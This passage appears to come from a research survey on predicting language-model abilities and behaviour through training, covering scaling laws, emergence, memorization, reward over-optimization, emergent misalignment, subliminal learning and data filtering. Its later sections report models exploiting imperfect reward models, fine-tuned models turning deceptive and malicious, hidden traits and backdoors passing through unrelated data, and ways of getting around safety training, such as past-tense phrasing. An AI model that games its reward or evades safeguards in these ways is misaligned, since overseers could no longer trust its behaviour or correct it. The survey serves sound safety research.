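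For small models, the remedy is to train more of them. If one run in five learns a different rule, a study with two seeds has a 64% chance of missing it. With five seeds the chance is 33%, and with 14 it is about 4%. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford even a second run, so they have to test the one they have on unfamiliar inputs. Internal signs like those Li and colleagues found could help them choose which inputs to test, but nobody has shown that they carry over from small transformers to large ones.

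## Predicting what a larger model will be able to do

A developer who can afford only one large training run would like to know in advance what the finished model will be able to do. Such a forecast takes two steps. The first goes from the training variables (model size, data and compute) to the loss, and the fitted laws described earlier do this fairly well. The second goes from the loss to the score on a downstream task, such as an exam. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula for the second step:

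score = a · e^(c·L) + b

L is the loss on a sample of ordinary text, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit separately for each task. If the formula holds, researchers can extrapolate from the scores of a few small models.

The second step, predicting task performance from loss, is the weaker one. The loss averages over every token of ordinary text, but a task may depend on only a few of them. Scoring answers as right or wrong also discards information. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.31, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but both models get the question wrong.

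### The emergence dispute

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models below a certain size score near chance and larger ones do much better. They called such abilities emergent. The loss doesn't predict these jumps, because it falls smoothly with scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the debate that followed. Some researchers took the jumps as evidence that a model must reach a certain size before it can learn certain concepts, but Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

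Their argument is easiest to see with exact match, a metric that counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. Suppose the answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
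| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The step from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest improvement in per-token accuracy, but it adds only 11 points to the score. The step from 0.9 to 0.95 is a sixth as large and adds 25 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. With 200 questions, the model in the first row has an 82% chance of getting none right and appearing to have no ability.

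If this is the whole explanation, the jump is predictable. A researcher can extrapolate the accuracy per token from small models and raise it to the tenth power. This magnifies any error in the extrapolation. If the predicted accuracy per token is 0.93 and the true value is 0.95, the predicted exact-match rate is 0.48 instead of 0.60. Exact match still matters even when a smooth metric is available, because an account number with one wrong digit is useless.

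The argument doesn't explain every jump. Zhao and colleagues, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, report that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, remain emergent. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for tasks that depend on a method. For example, a model that has learned to carry digits in addition will get nearly every digit of a long sum right, while one that hasn't will usually get at least one wrong.

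### Scores that split by random seed

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

This split between successful and failed runs can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, and the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The mean score rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90% between the second size and the third. A researcher with one run per size will probably see a jump too, but where it occurs depends on luck. Reusing a seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces in a small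 model have no meaningful relation to those in a larger one.

The addition experiment followed this pattern. At the model sizes where the most common score jumped, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. Highly successful runs did appear abruptly, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Runs did not usually succeed until the models were larger, so a single run per size would give too high an estimate of the minimum.

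The runs still formed two groups when exact match was replaced with the highest loss on any single token of each answer, averaged over the test. This quantity changes continuously as the model's probabilities change, which suggests that exact match had not created the groups.

They then tested language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training many large models from scratch would take too much compute, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of an existing model to random values and continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group near 0%, which failed to answer in the required format, and another at 25% (the guessing rate) or above. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around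 25% or above. The loss on the exam answers also split into groups, but the training loss did not, so it could not be used to identify the runs that had the ability.

This experiment mostly shows models relearning an answer format, which is a much smaller change than gaining knowledge or a new way to reason. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary pretraining, using Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random during training, when the model learned the attention patterns needed for the task. Sudden gains within a training run and jumps between model sizes could therefore have the same cause. Both studies use models far smaller than the ones developers most need forecasts for.

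Larger models don't always agree with each other more than smaller ones do. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, the three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The transformers that classified parentheses split between rules in the same way.

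Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs both the probability that a run acquires the ability and the score it will reach if it does. Estimating the probability takes many runs. If the true share of successes is 50%, an estimate from 80 seeds has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 22 for an estimate from five seeds. Developers can train that many seeds only for small models, so for a larger model they have to extrapolate the probability as well as the score.

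### How often task scores follow the loss

Predictions can also fail for reasons other than random variation. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues (2024), which had reported that downstream performance scales reliably. They found that the usual formula closely fit the results on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

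The figure describes one collection of tasks and models, and it may be too pessimistic for larger models, because a task with no trend may be too hard for every model in the study. The figure also counts good fits to existing models, which don't guarantee good predictions for the next one.

The choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on the RedPajama corpus with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two training corpora gave the same curve of score against loss with one validation text and clearly different curves with the other. This can happen because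 training on more code lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving conversation or common sense, so the same test scores are plotted at a lower loss.

Details of the test matter as well. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared both in the study by Gadre and colleagues and in one by Magnusson and colleagues (2025). Three of them showed different trends:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean law in the second. The first had used fewer answer choices.
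- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in the first study but not in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses.
- On MMLU, scores improved in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.

The BoolQ result is the least worrying, because including models with a wider range of losses would probably fix it. The other two results are harder to deal with, because a developer cannot know beforehand which version of a test will scale smoothly.

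### Equal loss and equal ability

Much of the irregularity disappears when the training data stay the same and researchers measure the loss on a task's correct answers instead of accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied over 6,000 checkpoints this way and found that the two losses follow a shifted power law:

L_task = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

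E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data can reach on ordinary text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it a little, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect.

They compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, an architecture that passes information along in a running state instead of using attention. Both models had about 420 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens:

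| Training data | Model | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have nearly the same loss on ordinary text, but their losses on the tasks differ by 0.87. Mamba and Llama models trained on the same dataset differ by at most 0.16 on the tasks. However, on FineWeb-Edu, Llama has a lower loss than Mamba on text but a higher loss on the tasks, and on one set of science questions the gap between the architectures is 0.46.

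Lourie and colleagues, who relied on this regularity in their small-model experiments, call it the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). If it holds, the design with the lower loss should also be more capable. Researchers can then use loss to compare two designs, even if they can't predict what either will be able to do.

It also doesn't guarantee equal scores. A Mamba model's loss on the answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, followed the power law closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Zhao and colleagues' results show that models trained on the same data with similar training loss can still differ sharply on a particular task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included several random seeds, but they mainly report losses averaged over many tasks, where such differences could largely cancel out. They mention two more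 possible exceptions. Models that use one shared table for input and output tokens seemed to follow a different curve, and other researchers got markedly different scaling by adding layers gradually during training.

### Better ways to get from loss to score

Bhagia and colleagues (2024), among others, improve the forecast by first predicting the loss on the task itself from compute, then converting that loss into accuracy. This avoids having to choose a validation text, though the conversion must still account for thresholds and random splits.

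Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, predict benchmark scores from a loss that weights some tokens more than others. They trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions, and found that equal compute led to different scores on common-sense and reasoning tasks. An unweighted average of the loss did not account for differences among public models either. So they trained a small addition to a language model to give each token a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted loss predicted accuracy through an S-shaped curve that starts at the accuracy of random guessing. They fitted the method to smaller public models and tested it on larger ones from the same families. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, which corresponds to typical errors of about 3 percentage points. The weighted texts came from the benchmarks themselves,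 so the weights may not suit other tasks. The method also needs the token losses of the model whose score it predicts, so to forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to predict its weighted loss.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue, instead of fitting a formula. The network uses the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted logistic curves. A low average can hide large errors on some tasks, because tasks on which the score barely changes are easy to predict. The method also doesn't explain why a task scales as it does, so it offers little guidance when training differs from the runs the network learned from.

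Other researchers use public models instead of training their own. According to Ge and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the benchmark scores of many such models to a few underlying dimensions of ability and related these to compute. This approach, called observational scaling laws, covers models trained on different data but depends heavily on a wide range of benchmarks.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after good later training. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with similar compute should score below. At 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's training compute, the curve is at 83% on instruction following (IFEval), 70% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and 54% on difficult competition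 mathematics. The curve rises with compute more consistently than the scores of pretrained models, which sometimes fall as compute increases.

Each boundary was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Because only 2% of models were meant to exceed the boundary, an error of 2 points could mean that twice as many did. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points for a constant that ignored compute. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the boundary too often, so the scores achievable with the same compute had risen. The test used only the range of compute that both periods covered, so it shows that some boundaries last for a while, but not that they can predict the performance of models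 larger than any in the data.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Many current abilities come from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and the training procedure makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For problems with checkable answers, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Training then optimizes the score directly, so predicting the score doesn't require the uncertain step of inferring it from the loss. But the model generates its own training data, which keep changing as it learns.

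Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the average success rate R after an amount of compute C with a saturating curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. They chose this form because it gave much more stable fits than a power law. The form also suits a score that cannot exceed 1.

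In the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of their recipe gave ceilings that differed by about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes may be due to chance.

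The fitted curve shows which changes raise the ceiling and which only speed up progress. Computing the output scores with more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe, but made little difference in the final one. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings, so a developer who picked the recipe with the best early score would have ended up with a lower ceiling.

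These forecasts cover a shorter range than those from scaling laws for pretraining. They extend a run by a factor of two or three, and because the formula assumes a fixed model and dataset, a larger model needs its own curve. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, performance on other benchmarks stopped improving while success on the held-out problems continued to rise.

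In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves work outside the training distribution. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then checked the predictions by training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions held up well on mathematics benchmarks but were much less reliable on coding and planning. Average scores across benchmarks were also easier to predict than scores on individual benchmarks.

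They compared the saturating curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. In the fitted range, the two were often almost indistinguishable. An example with R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.6, B = 2 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours shows why:

| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
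| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 40,000 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

With data up to 10,000 hours and ordinary noise, nobody could tell which curve was right. In the experiment, the run on mathematics alone followed the constant-gain law more closely, while the mixed run levelled off. The ceiling is the most useful number in the saturating curve, but it is hard to estimate before improvement begins to slow. Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a model in which RL changes how often the network uses each of its existing strategies. The derivation assumes a single training problem and holds only over a limited range of compute, so it can't be used to choose between the curves beyond that range.

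Success on the training domain also doesn't reliably predict changes in other abilities. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. Even within mathematics, a model's accuracy on a single attempt often rose while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. If RL raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 0.2% to 0.02%, average accuracy goes up, but the chance of solving the second problem in 1,024 attempts drops from 87% to 19%. On a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, both measures improved, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

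*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits laws for the best settings, model size, amount of data and performance, then checks them at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them. It argues that no scaling laws exist for arbitrary RL environments, so developers would have to establish separately for each kind of task whether performance can be predicted.

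## Predicting and changing behaviour through training

Developers also need to know about traits other than ability, such as whether a model will recite private text or give harmful advice. Forecasting such a trait is easier than redirecting a training run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen trait is hardest.

### Forecasting what a model memorizes

A training set may contain passages that the finished model should never recite. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether smaller models, or a large model's own earlier checkpoints, can be used to predict which passages the large model will memorize. It counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the sequence's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The large model was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and the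 smaller ones were Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order.

Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized sequences that the target also memorized. Recall is the share of the target's memorized sequences that the predictor also memorized. The compute column follows from the 6ND rule.

| Predictor | Share of target's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, fully trained | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
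| 1.4 billion, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9 billion, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12 billion, after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12 billion, after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model recites a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But the large model also recites many passages that the small one doesn't, so a developer can't use the small model to rule out memorization. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had failed to memorize 446 of every 1,000 sequences that the large model memorized.

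In the table, a fully trained smaller model predicts better than a partly trained checkpoint of a large one at equal compute. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of a coding error. Biderman, Khan and colleagues still describe checkpoints as the better predictors in their 2026 paper, but the corrected figures do not support this claim once compute is taken into account. They acknowledge that the forecasting problem is unsolved.

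The total amount memorized is easier to predict. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) confirms that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. It also finds that memorizing one set of sequences helps a model memorize new ones faster, even when the sequences have no statistical structure. This may be one reason why *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that neither the growing supply of sequences nor repeated exposure to duplicates could by itself explain how memorization built up in the largest Pythia model.

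### Does the order of the data matter?

*Pythia* (2023) concluded that the order of training data makes little difference to what a model memorizes. The number of memorized sequences in each batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if memorization were equally likely in every batch. The researchers had expected models to memorize later data more.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, reversed this conclusion on the same models with a method from econometrics. A model's predictions on a batch improve partly because it trained on that batch and partly because it is getting better at language in general. To separate the two, they subtracted the improvement on text the model never trained on:

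memorization = (change on the trained batch) − (change on held-out text)

Lesci and colleagues measured memorization by comparing how much the log-likelihood of a batch rises after the model trains on it with how much that of held-out text rises. If the first rises by 60 and the second by 45, memorization accounts for 15. The immediate effect of training on a batch was strongest early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the model had forgotten many early batches, and memorization was strongest for the last ones. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large steps at a high learning rate overwrite earlier information. The pattern was similar across model sizes, so results from a model with 410 million parameters could be used to predict the pattern in one with 12 billion.

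The first test probably missed the effect because it is small. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found it in both Pythia and OLMo models, but the correlation between a sequence's position in training and its likelihood was only 0.001 to 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 40,000 sequences for the estimate to be two standard errors from zero. With up to a million sequences, the evidence was very strong, enough to identify which base model someone had fine-tuned. The evidence also suggested that one Pythia model that researchers often use to study training had been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one documented.

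Lesci and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training, where the model has more time to forget it. This has only a weak effect, and removing duplicates works far better. In one study cited by the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), removing duplicates made memorized output ten times rarer. Early placement may also be unsafe for repeated text, since *Don't Forget!* (2026) reports that much of Pythia's memorization happens very early in pretraining. The *Hubble* (2025) models allow a controlled experiment, which would give better evidence than records of existing runs. Six models with 1 billion parameters each received the same kinds of inserted text, but during different stretches of training.

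### Optimizing an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

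They measured optimization by the KL divergence, K. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimized model's answers are under that model than under the original one. With d = √K, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · ln d)

Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, for which K = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The peaks are at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, best-of-n sampling gives:

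| n | K | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is then hardly better than choosing from four.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. Few results on model behaviour are predicted in advance like this. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the peak score predictable for other proxy sizes. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same K. Penalizing K during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

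The pattern has turned up in other settings:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that have no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.
- In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a written checklist. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.
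- *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where the true reward could be calculated exactly. After 150 steps one proxy reported 0.940, although the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

The fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overstates every reward by the same amount, it still ranks answers perfectly and does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) accordingly argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers determines the result. A developer therefore can't judge the danger from a reward model's average accuracy.

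More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the probability that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. With p = 0.01, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only 12%. The safe amount of optimization, K, should therefore grow only as the logarithm of M. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model also slows over-optimization, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round gains less than the one before.

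All of this requires a gold score to compare with the proxy. In ordinary training, the developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score has peaked.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause failures outside the task being trained, unlike over-optimization. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on unrelated questions, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material, so insecure code alone can't be the cause.

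*Follow the Gradient* also cites a 2026 explanation that different harmful fine-tuning datasets push a model towards the same internal direction for general misalignment, and that this general solution has a lower loss and is more stable than one confined to the narrow task. If so, gradient descent spreads misalignment beyond the narrow task because the general solution is easier to reach.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so stopping training early could prevent it. With medical training data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

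In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at an equal or lower training loss. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because early stopping gives up the last small reduction in training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use this to choose which questions to watch.

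Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the direction fine-tuning adds to the model turns abruptly at one point in the run, which could be a warning sign of misalignment. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible transition that predicted when misalignment began. Internal representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and its behaviour was sensitive to superficial features of the training text. For now, testing the behaviour of saved checkpoints is a better guide to when to stop a run than waiting for an abrupt internal change.

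### Subliminal learning

Traits can also spread through data that have no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lays out the procedure:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example with an instruction to love cats.
2. Collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
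3. Fine-tune a student model on these requests and answers.
4. Ask the student about topics related to the trait, such as its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to answer "cat", even after researchers filter out every visible reference to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this can happen when both models start from the same weights, θ₀. In a simplified version, the teacher takes one small gradient step, v, towards the trait. On any input, its output changes by about Jv, where J is the table of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output. That step is

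u = η Jᵀ(Jv), and so v · u = η ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

Because v points downhill on the trait's loss, a small step u cannot raise that loss, whatever the input was about.

For example, take a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights at zero, and let the trait be a high output on the input (1, 1). The teacher's step changes its weights to (0.1, 0.1), which raises that output to 0.2. A student with the same starting weights is trained only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher's output is 0.1. Matching that output changes the student's weights to (0.1, 0) and raises its output on (1, 1) to 0.1, so it acquires half of the trait from an input that doesn't test for it. A student that starts at (5, −5) also has an output of zero on (1, 1), but matching the same data lowers its first weight to 0.1 and its output on (1, 1) to −4.9. The difference in starting weights affects this output far more than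 the teacher's step does.

In the first experiments, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, which fits this argument. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal, so the signal can't lie in their meaning. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in initial weights, data order, training corpus, size or architecture.

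This is consistent with the mathematics, which shows that a shared start is sufficient but not that it is necessary. But it means developers can't rely on an unrelated teacher to prevent subliminal learning. Separately trained networks agree to some extent on which inputs are similar, and they may also share enough structure for a preference to shift their outputs in similar ways. One setting in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also gave the student the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which carry much more information than sampled numbers and may make a weak signal easier to detect.

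*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Related traits can also transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour often made the student more likely to name similar colours, which a test for the exact trait would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites transfer of capabilities and backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a hidden trigger). It also warns that the usual experiments can't distinguish a student that loves owls from one that merely tends to mention them.

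### Removing data before training

If unwanted traits come from the training data, developers can change the data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed text on dual-use biology (knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon) and trained the models from scratch. Compared with models trained on unfiltered text, these models did poorly on questions about the removed topics and equally well on general tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

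The main advantage of filtering was that the models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. This is a strong result compared with safeguards added after training, but the attack was small. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining a model of this size takes 138 billion tokens, so the attack used at most about 0.2% of the pretraining compute. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt.

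Filtering training data works best for specialized facts that the model can't infer from the remaining text. It is much less clear how to filter out a tendency to deceive, since fiction, history and news are full of deception.

### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the data but controlling where the network stores what it learns from them. Their method, gradient routing, changes the update for each example x to

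θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(θ(t); x)

where m(x) is a list of multipliers, one per parameter, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For text on virology, a developer could set m to 1 for a small block of neurons and to 0 everywhere else. After training, deleting the block should remove the knowledge of virology and little else.

Unlike ordinary filtering, the method can tolerate some missing labels. Once the block predicts virology text well, an unlabelled passage on the same subject has a low loss, so it produces only a small gradient in the rest of the network. However, developers have to choose the block and the labels before training, and deleting the block may reduce the model's general performance. The language models in the original experiments had at most 0.7 billion parameters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues count gradient routing and data filtering among the more robust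 methods that could supplement fixes made after training.

### Pretraining on text about AI behaviour

Developers can also add training text that illustrates the behaviour they want. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using documents written by other language models in which an AI system faces a dilemma and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. Adding documents about aligned behaviour to pretraining cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while documents about misaligned behaviour increased it. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

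The size of the effect warrants some caution because the researchers wrote the documents to match scenarios in their own evaluation. A model trained on many stories about an AI system accepting oversight may select the answer that accepts oversight in a similar question, but not act that way during a long task. Generating the extra text took little compute compared with training the model, but each comparison required another pretraining run.

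### Correcting a model before or after pretraining

Correcting a model after pretraining changes its behaviour a great deal with little compute, which is the best evidence for this approach. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models on human feedback, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. Developers can repeat such training when they discover a new problem, whereas fixing a gap in a pretraining filter may require training a new model. Some problems begin after pretraining, so no pretraining filter could remove them. One is emergent misalignment, which developers can often prevent by stopping fine-tuning earlier.

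Biderman, Khan and colleagues list several ways later safety training has failed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it, and asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data can get around it. If the model still has the knowledge, someone may find a way to recover it. The tamper-resistance of filtered models is the best evidence that keeping the knowledge out of the training data avoids this problem. Filtering is most valuable for open models, which anyone can fine-tune. Even there, *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering complements circuit-breaking, a later training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests.

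The evidence from large models is uneven. Developers have trained leading commercial models with human feedback for years, and emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o, which was a leading model at the time. The memorization forecasts stop at 12 billion parameters, and the over-optimization curves come from small proxies and simulated human judgements. The controlled comparisons described here for filtering, gradient routing and pretraining on text about AI all used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment gets stronger with size, so results from small models could underestimate some risks, and remedies tested on them may not work equally well on the largest models.

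## Arguments for and against an experimental science of deep learning

Researchers disagree about the significance of findings like these. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory is emerging. Biderman and colleagues want research to explain how training produces a behaviour, so that developers don't have to rely on correcting it later. Jeffares and van der Schaar think much of the effort goes into puzzles that hardly matter in practice.

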